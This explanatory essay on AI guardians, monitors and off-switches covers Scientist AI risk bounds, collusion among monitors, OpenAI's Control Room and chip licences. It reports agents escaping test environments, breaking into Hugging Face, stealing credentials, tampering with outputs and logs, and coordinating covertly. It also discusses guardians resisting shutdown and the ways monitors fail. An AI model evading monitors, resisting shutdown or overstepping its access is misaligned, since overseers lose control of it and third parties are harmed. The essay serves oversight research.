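The system also has to refuse contradictory questions. The probability of *Y* given *X* is the probability that both are true divided by the probability of *X*. If *X* is impossible, this is zero divided by zero, and any answer fits the training equally well, so a hidden goal could determine which answer the system gives.

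Bengio and colleagues say more research is needed on how agency might emerge in such a system. They don't claim the guardrail would guarantee safety against a powerful agent that hid its goals.

### A bound on the risk

A guardian that uses probabilities can still be wrong about how the world works. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, look for an upper limit on the true risk of an action when nobody knows which theory of the world is true. They imagine a committee in which one unknown member has the right theory. If the committee votes, that member may be outvoted. If it always adopts the most pessimistic forecast, it will never underestimate the risk, but it will rarely approve anything.

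Their compromise weighs each theory's forecast by how plausible the theory is after seeing the data. Suppose a guardian has four theories about an action:

| Theory | Plausibility | Chance of harm | Plausibility × chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1% | 0.06% |
| B | 25% | 0.5% | 0.125% |
| C | 10% | 8% | 0.8% |
| D | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |

The average forecast is the sum of the last column, about 1.5%, so a guardian that used the average with a threshold of 5% would approve the action. The cautious guardian instead uses the forecast of the theory with the highest number in the last column. That theory is C, and its forecast of 8% is above the threshold, so the guardian blocks the action.

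Bengio and colleagues prove that once there is enough data, the cautious forecast is never lower than the true chance of harm. This holds under three conditions:

- The true theory is among those the guardian considers, and the guardian gave it some plausibility at the start.
- The theories can be listed one by one, and no two of them make identical predictions.
- The observations are independent samples from one unchanging source.

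The proof doesn't establish how much data is enough. The last condition also fails for most agents, because their own actions affect what they observe next.

A second result does not require that condition. The guardian ranks its theories from most to least plausible and keeps theory *n* if *p*ₙ ≥ α(*p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ), where *p* is plausibility and α is a number the designers choose. It then uses the highest forecast among the theories it keeps. If α is 0.1 in the example, the guardian keeps theory C, because 10% is more than a tenth of 95%, and drops theory D, because 5% is less than a tenth of 100%. The forecast is again 8%. If α were 0.04, the guardian would also keep D, and the forecast would be 10%.

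With probability at least 1 − δ, this forecast is never too low if α is smaller than δ times the plausibility the guardian first gave the true theory. This condition can be very demanding. If the guardian first gave the true theory one chance in 1,000, and the designers accept a 1% chance that the bound ever fails, α must be below one in 100,000. The guardian then has to take some extremely far-fetched theories seriously, and any one of them can block an action.

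Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, which exploded if a payout was too high. The agent had up to 25 turns and didn't know which of 1,024 possible settings determined the payouts. Over 10,000 episodes, a guardian with a very small α rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare and the agent earned little. With α close to 1, the guardian seldom intervened and explosions were frequent. With α between these extremes, the guardian did about as well as one that used the average forecast.

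Each setting started with a plausibility of one in 1,024, so a bound that holds 95% of the time needs an α below about 0.00005. The middling values of α are far above this, so they come with no guarantee. For actions that really had a 50% chance of causing an explosion, a guardian with a large α usually underestimated the danger.

A low risk limit for each action can still allow a high total risk. Even a guardian that had the true settings often let the agent blow up when the limit was 10% per turn, because 25 turns at that risk give a 93% chance of an explosion. A grid AI that sends an order every five seconds sends about 6.3 million a year. A guardian that approved orders with a risk of up to one in a million could still let through about six harmful ones a year.

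Bengio and colleagues list several problems that must be solved before the bound can be used in a working guardian. The exact calculation is far too large for any real system, so a neural network would have to approximate it. The agent might then learn to find actions that the network wrongly rates as safe.

### LawZero's safety case

According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025, with $40 million from philanthropists, to build a Scientist AI. In July 2026, LawZero released a mathematical argument that the predictor itself is unlikely to turn out dangerous.

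*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) also changes the blocking rule. The guardian compares the risk of acting with the risk of not acting, and blocks an action if it raises the *log-odds* of harm (the logarithm of the chance of harm divided by the chance of no harm) by more than a threshold α. This α is different from the one in the slot-machine test.

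The change matters when doing nothing is also dangerous. Suppose a blackout has a 20% chance of happening if the grid AI does nothing and a 10% chance if it connects more reactors. A guardian with a fixed threshold of 5% would block the order to connect them, leaving the risk at 20% instead of 10%. Under the new rule, the guardian allows the order because connecting the reactors lowers the log-odds of a blackout by about 0.8. This addresses the worry that halting an AI is itself an action, as long as the guardian can forecast what a halt would do.

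The safety argument is that, of all the predictors training might produce at a given level of accuracy, a small fraction *R* would be dangerous even with the guardrail in place. Training might make these more common by up to a factor of *C*, so the chance of ending up with a dangerous one is at most *C* × *R*. For example, if one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training makes dangerous ones at most 1,000 times more common, the chance is at most one in a million.

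Bengio and colleagues give two reasons to expect a small result. *R* should be small because serious harm would take many wrong approvals that fit together. If a plan needs 20 approvals, and a random fault causes a wrong approval one time in ten, the chance of getting all 20 is one in 10²⁰. *C* should be small because training never rewards a predictor for its effects on the world, so nothing pushes it towards the dangerous ones. The argument depends on both numbers, and neither has been measured.

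The calculation with 20 approvals also assumes that the faults are independent. If the guardian's data contained nothing about a new kind of cyberattack, it might wrongly approve all 20 steps for the same reason. Bengio and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this kind of failure. It shows only that the predictor is unlikely to be dangerous as judged by the best conclusions from its data. They also exclude deliberate misuse, tampering with the data or starting assumptions, and interactions between several such predictors.

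LawZero doesn't yet have a complete method for preparing the system's training data, which has to mark what is a direct observation and what is only someone's claim. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the system the "ideal solution" for monitoring the most advanced AIs, but says that the case rests on assumptions and is not an absolute guarantee. According to Be Giant, LawZero plans to show its first working products in 2027 and to use them first to block other AIs' harmful actions.

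### Law enforcers, a nanny and a council

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni had proposed *AI guardians* in 2016 for a more everyday purpose. They worried that AI systems that learn could drift from the law and their owners' instructions, and that people couldn't keep track of these systems without help from other AI. For example, a self-driving car might learn to speed by observing the traffic around it. A guardian could examine the car's records after a crash, or monitor its speed on the road and hold it to the limit.

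This guardian applies a standard it didn't set, so it is somewhat removed from directing the cars it watches. But the standard is clear only for specific rules, such as speed limits. If the law requires drivers to take due care, the guardian has to decide what due care means, and by doing so a thousand times a day it will in practice set the standard for all of those cars.

In 2012 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel asked whether humanity should build a global *AI Nanny* to delay the arrival of superintelligence until people understood it better. The Nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than people, have access to worldwide surveillance and control a large force of robots. It would be designed to direct as well as to stop, because it would work to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity in addition to preventing dangerous technologies.

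The Nanny's limits are part of its own goals. It would be strongly inhibited from changing those goals, from quickly making itself more intelligent, and from doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. It would also have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. But the Nanny would be the one to judge what the majority would oppose. It would also be required to stop any technology that threatened its ability to do its job, which might include a working off switch for the Nanny.

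A third arrangement has several guardians watch one another, with none in charge. Different organisations would build them separately, and a major action would need approval from a majority. If five guardians each have a 10% chance of being corrupt, and these chances are independent, the chance that at least three are corrupt is about 0.9%.

If the guardians can also halt one another, they become a danger themselves. If each of five guardians has a 1% chance per year of wrongly halting each of the others, the chance of at least one false halt in a year is 18%. A guardian that expected to be halted might also halt the others first. Requiring a majority for a halt would help with both problems, but a majority that shared a mistake could then halt the one guardian that was right.

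### When the definition of harm is wrong

A guardian can do exactly what its designers specified and still cause damage, as MCAS did. Suppose the grid guardian's designers define harm as customers losing power. The guardian would block every planned outage for repairs, and the lines would wear out until they failed.

One remedy is to have the guardian consider many interpretations of harm and block any plan that is harmful under at least one of them. This causes more false stops. If there were 30 interpretations and each wrongly classified 1% of harmless plans as harmful, independently of the others, the guardian would block about 26% of harmless plans. Whoever decides which interpretations are plausible enough to count also gains a good deal of influence over the primary system.

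The definition can also go wrong because of the records the guardian learns from. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts when harm happens with one that predicts when someone records harm. While the records are accurate, both theories make the same predictions, so no amount of data can distinguish them. Once the records start missing real harm, the data favour the second theory, which is the wrong one.

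Suppose five harmful events have clean records, and the right theory gave each clean record a 10% chance while the wrong theory gave it a 100% chance. If the two theories started out equally plausible, the wrong one is now 100,000 times as plausible as the right one. The guardian will then approve a plan that blows up a transformer, as long as the plan also disables the meter.

The proposed remedy is to treat tampering with the records as a harm in its own right and keep both theories under consideration, so that the guardian blocks the first attempt. Keeping both theories requires designers to choose a small α, which makes the guardian more cautious about everything else. The guardian has its best chance of catching tampering at the first attempt, because each successful attempt makes it worse at spotting the next.

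### From preventing harm to taking control

A guardian that checks whether one action is too risky has a narrow job. If its designers instead give it the goal of keeping total harm low, harm that happens while it is switched off also counts. Suppose it predicts one harmful event a year while it is running and five while it is off. A month of maintenance would then add a third of a harmful event on average, which gives the guardian a reason to prevent the maintenance. Although its goal is safety, it has the same reason to resist shutdown as the grid AI did.

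Even a goal of making accurate predictions could have this effect. Bengio and colleagues warn that a system trained to maximise its long-term accuracy might try to make the world more predictable. A guardian could do that simply by blocking more actions, since a grid where nothing changes is easy to predict. Its prediction about a blocked action also can't be proved wrong, because nobody finds out what the action would have done.

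Their remedy is to give the guardian no long-term goal and ask it what would happen if its answer had no effect. But its answer does affect the real world, so the guardian may accurately predict a situation that never arises. If it predicts a power shortage, people may rush to charge their batteries and cause one, whereas there may be no shortage if it predicts none. In that case both predictions would come true, and the data wouldn't determine which one to make.

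In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues handle such cases by having separate software, rather than the predictor, choose among the predictions that would come true, using written criteria that people can audit. Whoever writes the criteria is therefore choosing between futures, which is a small amount of direction.

A guardian without goals is also less useful. It can reject the substation plan, but it won't warn anyone that the substations are already vulnerable unless somebody asks.

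### Retraining and capture

Retraining can change a guardian that was safe at launch. The grid box described earlier produced about fifty false stops for every real one. If a guardian had the same record and operators marked each false stop as a mistake, it would get about fifty training examples favoring leniency for every one favoring strictness. It would soon make fewer real stops as well as fewer false ones.

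The Scientist AI's training rule is meant to prevent this. Results from deployment can't be used to adjust the current version or to choose between versions. They can only be added to the data for a later version, as ordinary observations for it to explain. The drawback is that engineers can't pick the version that has worked best in deployment, and a gap they have discovered may remain until they train the next version.

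The later data will also be incomplete because it won't include outcomes for the actions the guardian blocked. If an early version wrongly blocked every new kind of repair, its successor would have no examples of those repairs going well.

People can also change a guardian on purpose. A ministry could add "public disorder" to the list of harms, and AI systems across the country would stop helping people organise protests without anyone ordering them to. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone might engineer the data or starting assumptions to steer the system towards harmful outcomes, and their theorem doesn't cover this. An honest predictor wouldn't prevent it, because it would apply whatever definition of harm it was given.

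One remedy is to publish the definition of harm and require several separate bodies to approve any change, but this slows down fixes. If a new attack gets past the guardian on Monday, the bodies may not agree on a fix until Friday, and a body that wants the gap to remain can withhold its approval for longer.

LawZero relies partly on its status as a non-profit. HotNews.ro's *Cel mai citat cercetător din lume afirmă că a devenit mult mai* reports that LawZero's board includes the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. A board can supervise how LawZero builds the guardian, but it has less control over a company that installs the guardian and sets a threshold so high that it never blocks anything.

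### A common interest with the primary system

A guardian with goals of its own may share some of them with the AI it watches. Suppose an auditor AI discovers that the grid AI has been hiding something. If it reports this, engineers may inspect every AI in the company, including the auditor, so an auditor with something to hide would do better to keep quiet. Karnofsky's *High-level hopes for AI alignment* lists this as one of the main ways that using AIs to check other AIs could fail.

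His remedy is to reward the two systems for different things. If the primary system earns reward for answers that people rate highly, the auditor can earn it by showing that a highly rated answer is misleading. Developers could also train several AIs only to find and repair security flaws, rewarding each for those the others missed. An AI that kept a flaw secret for later use would then lose the reward for it, and another AI might still find the flaw.

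Rewarding an auditor for convincing complaints also gives it a reason to make false ones convincing, so people have to judge which complaints are true. Karnofsky concedes that repeated audits could train the primary system to deceive auditors, though he thinks deceiving another AI much like itself may be harder to learn than deceiving a person.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

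All of these remedies work better if the guardian and the primary system fail in different ways, but two studies from 2025 suggest that current language models often fail in similar ways.

In "Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight", Goel and colleagues measured how similar two models' mistakes are. Counting how often the models agree would be misleading, because two models that each get 90% of questions right will agree on at least 80% even if they never make the same mistake. The researchers therefore subtracted the agreement expected by chance, given the models' accuracy.

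The researchers then had nine models judge other models' written answers to exam questions. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match. Better models tend to be more alike, which could explain part of this, but the judges still gave similar models higher marks after the researchers controlled for accuracy. In a separate comparison of 130 models, the more capable models made mistakes that were more alike.

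In "Correlated Errors in Large Language Models", Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and on a task screening job applicants' CVs. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question, they would have agreed about 33% of the time.

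Models from the same company or with the same basic design made more similar mistakes. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and designs differed. Buying the guardian from a competitor may therefore help less than it seems to, especially for the most capable systems.

Shared mistakes could make a guardian much less effective. Suppose the grid AI makes a dangerous mistake in 5% of its plans, and the guardian would miss 5% of those mistakes if its errors were independent of the grid AI's. One plan in 400 would then be dangerous and get through. If the guardian instead repeated half of the grid AI's mistakes, one plan in 40 would.

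The evidence has limits. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even people who had never met would sometimes choose the same ones. Answering exam questions is also very different from judging a plan for a power grid, and none of these models was trying to deceive anyone. A Scientist AI would be trained quite differently from today's language models and might make different mistakes, but nobody can measure that until one exists.

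### Whether guardians would collude

Models that share mistakes may all miss the same danger by accident. *Collusion* is worse, because the models would notice the danger and hide it. Eric Drexler, in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, argues that designers can readily prevent collusion among AIs that answer questions, even superintelligent ones that nobody trusts. He lists conditions that make it easier or harder:

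| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|
| Few AIs need to take part | Many AIs need to take part |
| It works even if some refuse | One refusal ruins it |
| The AIs have similar histories and aims | Their histories differ and their aims conflict |
| Any AI can communicate with any other | Information flows only through a few channels |
| They meet repeatedly and see each other's choices | Each makes one decision and sees little |
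| All of them know these facts | They lack shared knowledge of their situation |

Drexler argues that good engineering already favours the right-hand column. Developers who want good answers will have several different AIs compete to propose them and several others look for faults. They will also reuse fixed models that don't remember earlier problems. In his wider scheme, some AIs propose plans and others advise on them, but people set the direction by choosing among the plans. Specialised AIs then carry out the steps.

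The argument's strength is that one honest critic may be enough to expose a deceptive answer. Suppose each critic has a 20% chance of exposing one. If ten critics decide independently, the chance that none exposes it is about 11%. With thirty, it is about 0.1%. But if the thirty are copies that always decide alike, the chance is 80%, the same as with a single critic.

The findings on shared mistakes therefore count against Drexler's case, though not decisively. AIs from different companies may be less diverse than his argument requires, but the findings don't show that they would cooperate to hide something, and designers could still give them conflicting aims.

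Keeping AIs apart may also be harder than Drexler suggests. The supposedly isolated agents in the OpenAI test described earlier found a way to communicate. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio says agents in recent incidents coordinated towards goals nobody had specified. Drexler could fairly reply that these agents met most of the conditions in the left-hand column. They came from one company, worked through long tasks and could see what the others were doing. His argument covers AIs that answer single questions, and it gets weaker as developers replace them with agents.

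AIs might be able to coordinate without messaging each other. Two copies of a model could each keep quiet because each had worked out that the other would. They could also leave traces in a shared place, such as comments in code they both edit.

People also have to recognise which critic is honest. If one AI says a plan is a trap and nine say it is safe, Karnofsky doubts that people could always tell whom to believe. The eight-year-old in his analogy may be unable to follow an argument between two adults. People could avoid having to judge the argument by halting every plan that drew an objection, but they would then stop more harmless plans. If thirty critics each independently objected to 2% of harmless plans, about 45% of harmless plans would draw at least one objection.

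### Who guards the guardian

If a primary system needs a guardian because people can't fully trust it, the guardian may need one too, and so on without end. Bengio and colleagues suggest guarding one instance of Scientist AI with another when the stakes are high. The second instance could check whether releasing the first one's answer would do harm. This check could catch a random error, but a design flaw would probably affect both instances.

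Bloomfield and Rushby propose guarding AI-based guards with simpler ones. The series can end because the last guard is a conventional device that engineers can verify completely.

For the grid, the simplest guard could enforce rules like these:

- The guardian can only allow or block an order, so it can't send one of its own.
- If the guardian doesn't answer within two seconds, a simple controller takes over.
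- Nobody can run the guardian if its software differs from the approved version.
- After ten blocks in a day, the decision passes to people.

A simple guard can apply these rules without understanding the plan. Together they keep a faulty guardian from gaining new powers, from changing unnoticed and from steering the grid AI through endless vetoes. But the grid needs the guardian for judgments a simple guard can't make, such as whether to approve the new substation software, so the guard can't tell whether the guardian got them right.

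Engineers can test those approvals by slipping in plans they know are harmful. If the guardian blocks 3,000 of these plans in a row, and the plans are typical of real threats, engineers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 harmful plans. But engineers can only test for the kinds of harm they understand, and the guardian might recognise the test.

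## Monitors and off-switches at AI companies and on chips

AI companies already use AI models to watch other AI models, though these monitors are much cruder than the proposed Scientist AI. The monitors mostly watch *agents*, language models that run in a loop so they can plan, use software tools and respond to the results. By late 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had connected its monitor to a central off-switch after two incidents in which its agents got out of their test environments.

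### A monitor that pages staff

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitor that works in stages. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a word or part of a word. They pass anything suspicious to slower and more expensive AI investigators, which examine the agent's actions and its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes down as it works. The company's rules then set out what should happen:

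1. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitor picking up worrying activity.
2. If the agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams.
3. The teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false.
4. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity.

The fourth step makes stopping the default. An engineer who can't make sense of an alert should pause the agent. Unlike a train's brakes, though, this rule needs somebody to apply it. OpenAI's technical report on the first incident describes work on ending tests automatically if nobody answers the alert. OpenAI eventually aims for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

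The monitor has to cover all evaluations and reinforcement learning in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra, a stronger model, it has to cover every use of tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power the work needs, so the company can always save money by monitoring less.

A similar monitor checks customers' agents and can stop a conversation. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* explains that the monitor reviews actions asynchronously, so the agent doesn't wait for approval before each step. The monitor can therefore halt an agent but can't reliably block a particular action. It can also miss problems or flag legitimate work.

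*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that earlier tests hadn't caught. OpenAI later restored limited access with a monitor that follows the model's whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. If the alarm was false, the user can resume the session. This resolves false stops quickly, but it leaves the decision to someone who wants the job finished.

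### The Hugging Face incident as a test of stopping

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. In late May, an internal team saw forbidden internet access and an agent using an unauthorised message board. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to the hacking test. According to OpenAI, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

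On 5 July, staff took an internal service offline after the agents overloaded it, and cancelled the agents' credentials. The tests resumed two days later. The managers handling the response didn't yet understand how much the agents were communicating, although the internal team had seen some of this communication in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

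Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself. Its security software uses a language model to pick out real threats from routine noise, and this flagged the attack. Staff then closed the security holes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. When the company published Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it still didn't know which model was behind the attack. The accounts of the two companies give this order of events:

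| Date in July | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 | Agents break into part of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion, source unknown |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks whether the intrusion affected its own data |
| 19 | An alert about OpenAI's internal systems leads staff to start stopping the test |
| 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
| 23 | OpenAI's teams report that they have shut down all work with the family of models mainly responsible |
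| 29 | Staff find one more version of the model running and shut it down |

Finding the source took seven days from the end of the intrusion, or four from Hugging Face's announcement. It might have taken longer if the agents hadn't also attacked OpenAI's own systems, because that attack set off the alert on 19 July. Until then, OpenAI didn't know what the agents were doing, although it was able to switch them off. Hugging Face could only remove the agents from its own systems.

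A false stop also hindered the response. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked analysis of the attackers' commands because the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the days it would normally expect.

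OpenAI claims that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Its chain-of-thought monitors weren't running on these tests, and it had switched off other safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability. The claim is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI also used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour, so catching the same agents again is an easy test. A page also might not have stopped the agents, since staff had an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, and let the test continue.

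### From the alert to the stop

The new system had to handle a real incident on 20 September, when an agent in training reached the public internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that the alert came about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and that a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert, five times as long as the 30-minute rule allows.

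This time the monitor worked but the stop failed. At Salem, operators stepped in only 25 seconds after the same kind of failure. OpenAI responded to its own incident by pausing all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, training resumed on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet.

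On 9 November, OpenAI announced a central off-switch called Control Room. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) describes how it handles a research job:

1. The job registers with Control Room under an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough to run, and receives an ID.
2. The job attaches this ID whenever it asks a model for output.
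3. Before answering, the computers that run the model check with Control Room that the job still has permission.
4. If a person or the monitor has ordered a stop, Control Room refuses permission and the model produces nothing more for that job.

The stop takes effect within 35 seconds. The Indian Express article *OpenAI's new kill switch can stop 'rogue' AI models in 35 seconds* attributes the delay to stored permissions, which the system briefly reuses to handle the volume of requests. If Control Room breaks down or an attacker interferes with it, the models refuse every request until it recovers. The Insider reports that this already applied to research on the most advanced models and that OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest within days.

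This is the fail-safe principle of a reactor trip, so an agent that crashed Control Room would stop itself and everyone else's research. An agent running outside Control Room would be unaffected, so OpenAI keeps checking for models running outside it.

Control Room stops the model but leaves the job's own code running. If an agent had already started an ordinary program that deleted files, that program might keep running without the model.

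Most of the remaining delay comes from people. The July attackers left more than 17,000 recorded events over about three days, or roughly four a minute. At that rate, they would leave about two more in 35 seconds, and about 240 in the hour that OpenAI's rules allow for sending an alert and judging it. Removing the human decision would save nearly all of that hour, but every false alarm would then cause an unnecessary stop.

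### Why most alarms are false

Suppose agents take 1,000,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones:

- It catches 9 of the 10 harmful actions.
- It also flags 0.1% of 999,990 harmless actions, which is about 1,000.
- Staff receive about 1,009 alarms, of which 9 are real.

More than 99% of the alarms are false, even though the monitor correctly clears 99.9% of harmless actions. If staff spent 30 minutes on each alarm, they would need about 500 hours to find the nine real ones. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor would have to wrongly flag only about one harmless action in 111,000.

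A second stage can filter out most false alarms, which is one reason to build a monitor like OpenAI's. If a more careful investigator confirmed 90% of the real alarms and 1% of the false ones, staff would receive about 18 alarms, of which about eight were real. However, the two stages together would miss 1.9 harmful actions on average instead of one. If both stages made the same mistakes, most of the 1,000 false alarms would still reach staff.

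The 90% in this example may be too high. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested its monitoring with 40 simulated attacks and ran each one ten times. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that half of the attacks were never caught and only eight were caught every time.

Axios also reports that the monitoring caught 50% of malicious behaviour. This is consistent with the other figures if it counts every attack caught at least once in ten trials. Twenty attacks meet that standard, but 12 of them escaped in at least one trial. The monitoring would then catch between 23% and 47% of the attacks in a single trial, on average. These lower figures are more relevant because the monitoring may have only one chance to catch an agent that attacks once.

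Anthropic designed these attacks for the test, so the results don't measure how often the monitoring would catch an ordinary mistake. Anthropic's system can also delay risky actions and alert people, but Axios describes the company's work as focused more on testing whether monitors can spot sabotage than on automatic shutdown. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, only some of which have since been fixed.

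### Agents that outlive the stop

Agents can start other agents to share the work. Suppose the agent that runs a power grid starts three sub-agents, one for each region, and each of those starts three more for individual substations. If an operator halts only the first agent, the other twelve can keep working, because each runs in its own loop and already has its instructions. They may also be harder to supervise, since the agent that collected their reports has stopped.

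One remedy is *recursive shutdown*, in which a stop order passes from each agent's controlling software to everything that agent started. This works only if the software has a complete record of which agent started which and every order arrives. If each of the twelve orders has a 99% chance of getting through, there is an 11% chance that at least one sub-agent keeps running.

Time limits can stop sub-agents even if no stop message reaches them. Each sub-agent could have permission to run for ten minutes at a time, and the software supervising its parent would have to keep renewing it. If the parent stops, the renewals stop too. The three regional agents would run out of time within ten minutes, but their supervising software might renew the substation agents' permissions just before that, so some substation agents could keep running for nearly twenty minutes. A central service that renewed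 every permission would remove this second delay.

Control Room can do much the same for agents inside one job if they all use the same ID. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells a product that cuts off agents' access instead. According to Axios, when an operator halts one request, one agent or a whole company account, the product blocks the credentials the agents need. This can stop a sub-agent that nobody has listed, as long as it relies on those credentials. It wouldn't have been enough in July, when the agents also used strangers' credentials.

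All of these methods become less reliable when agents cross from one organisation to another. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, distinguish agents that one organisation governs, agents from several organisations that share agreed rules, and agents on the open internet with no central authority. In the first case, the organisation can run a recursive shutdown itself. In the second, it needs its partners to pass on the order, and in the third, there may be nobody it can ask to do so. Reid and colleagues also warn that the number of events needing review can grow beyond what human supervisors are able to handle.

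### Whether a stop comes too late

Arnold and Scheutz argued in *The “big red button” is too late* (2018) that research on off-switches had focused on the wrong moment. The proposals they examined, including safe interruptibility and the off-switch game, are meant to keep an AI from blocking its off-switch, but they don't cover how anyone would know when to use it. If people wait until the AI misbehaves, some of the damage will already have happened. To act earlier, they need a way to predict misbehaviour.

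Their example is a self-driving car that slows down for people waiting at junctions. While learning to make faster journeys, the car might gradually stop recognising those people as pedestrians. Its off-switch would still work, but nobody would have a reason to use it until the car sped through a junction.

Arnold and Scheutz would instead test the AI continually while it is in use. A separate layer beneath the AI's own software would generate imaginary situations, let the AI respond to them in a simulation, and compare its decisions with rules that the AI couldn't change. The layer would include a simple shutdown mechanism, and an emergency button would be one of several back-ups.

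The July incident supports much of this argument. OpenAI later found in its records that, during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible, agents had increasingly probed parts of the system they weren't supposed to use. A check at that stage could have led the company to correct or abandon the model before it attacked anyone. By the time Hugging Face stopped the agents, they had already taken credentials and private data, and stopping them could not undo that.

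But the alternative depends on keeping the tests secret from the AI. Arnold and Scheutz themselves cite Volkswagen, whose cars reduced their emissions when the software detected a test. The July agents reasoned at length about how the company would grade them, and some tried to alter their own outputs or logs. OpenAI found no case of the agents changing the logs that its monitors read, which is a reason to keep those logs out of an agent's reach.

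A late stop can still prevent a lot of harm. A stop on 13 July would have kept the agents from gaining administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters on 19 July. How late a stop can come and still help depends on whether the harm keeps growing, as in a spreading intrusion, or is complete after one step, as when an agent publishes a secret.

### Off-switches in the chips

A large model may not run on a single machine that someone could unplug. Stan notes that large models run across data centres in many countries, that engineers build the centres to keep working when one part fails, and that a company may not control all of them. A switch built into the chips would cut off computing power to any model running on them.

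In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that, as Axios describes them, would run only with a valid *operating licence*. A licence could be a short digital message signed by the holder of a secret key. The chip would check the signature with a matching public key, which can confirm a signature but can't create one. The key holder could halt the chip by not signing the next licence.

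The length of the licence determines how quickly the key holder can stop a chip. If licences last 30 days, a chip could run for up to 30 days after the key holder decided to stop it, or 15 on average. If they last an hour, the chip would stop within an hour, but any fault that cut a data centre off from the key holder for longer than that would also shut down its chips. Hospitals and power companies that relied on those chips would need a backup. Control Room's stored permissions involve the same trade-off, but over seconds.

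An owner with physical access to a chip might try to disable the part that checks the licence. James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) therefore proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each chip, each checking the licence separately. A block would also generate a random number for the key holder to include in each new licence, so nobody could reuse an old one. An attacker would have to defeat the blocks throughout the chip without ruining it.

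Thousands of blocks protect well against someone attacking them one at a time but, like a third identical channel in a reactor, they do less against a shared fault. A mistake in the block's design would affect every copy, and a thief who stole the signing key could license every chip that accepted it. Using several different block designs would help with design mistakes but not with a stolen key.

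The choice of key holder matters as much as the circuit:

- **The AI developer** could stop its own models quickly, but the switch would add little independence to the ones it already has.
- **The chip maker** is separate from the developer, but it earns money from keeping customers' chips running.
- **A government** could stop a developer that refused to stop itself, and could also switch off a company or a country for political reasons.
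- **Several holders together** would make abuse harder. If all of them had to sign each licence, any one could cause a halt. If one signature were enough, a halt would need all of them to refuse.

Whoever holds the key could also direct the developer by attaching conditions to the next licence, such as a ban on certain research. With a simple licence, the chip checks only whether it may run, not what it is running. The key holder therefore needs another way to find out that a model is dangerous, and may have to halt harmless work to stop that model.

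These measures don't affect chips without the off-switch. The Center for a New American Security suggests that countries with access to advanced chips coordinate so that all of the newest ones include it. Even then, an AI that could move to older chips would escape the stop, though it might run more slowly. According to Axios, versions of the technology already exist, but engineers would have to strengthen them against determined attackers.

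### Who operates each switch

A monitor can be technically separate from an agent and still belong to the company that wants the agent's work. For each layer, the operator has a different reason to hesitate:

| Layer | Who can stop the AI | Why they might not |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitor and Control Room | The developer | A stop delays its own research |
| The pause in a long-running session | The developer's monitor, but the user can resume | The user wants the job finished |
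| MuleSoft's switch | The company using the agents | It relies on the agents' work |
| Chip licence | The key holder | The holder may not know what the chips are running |
| Embedded evaluators | Not yet settled | They may have no power to stop anything |

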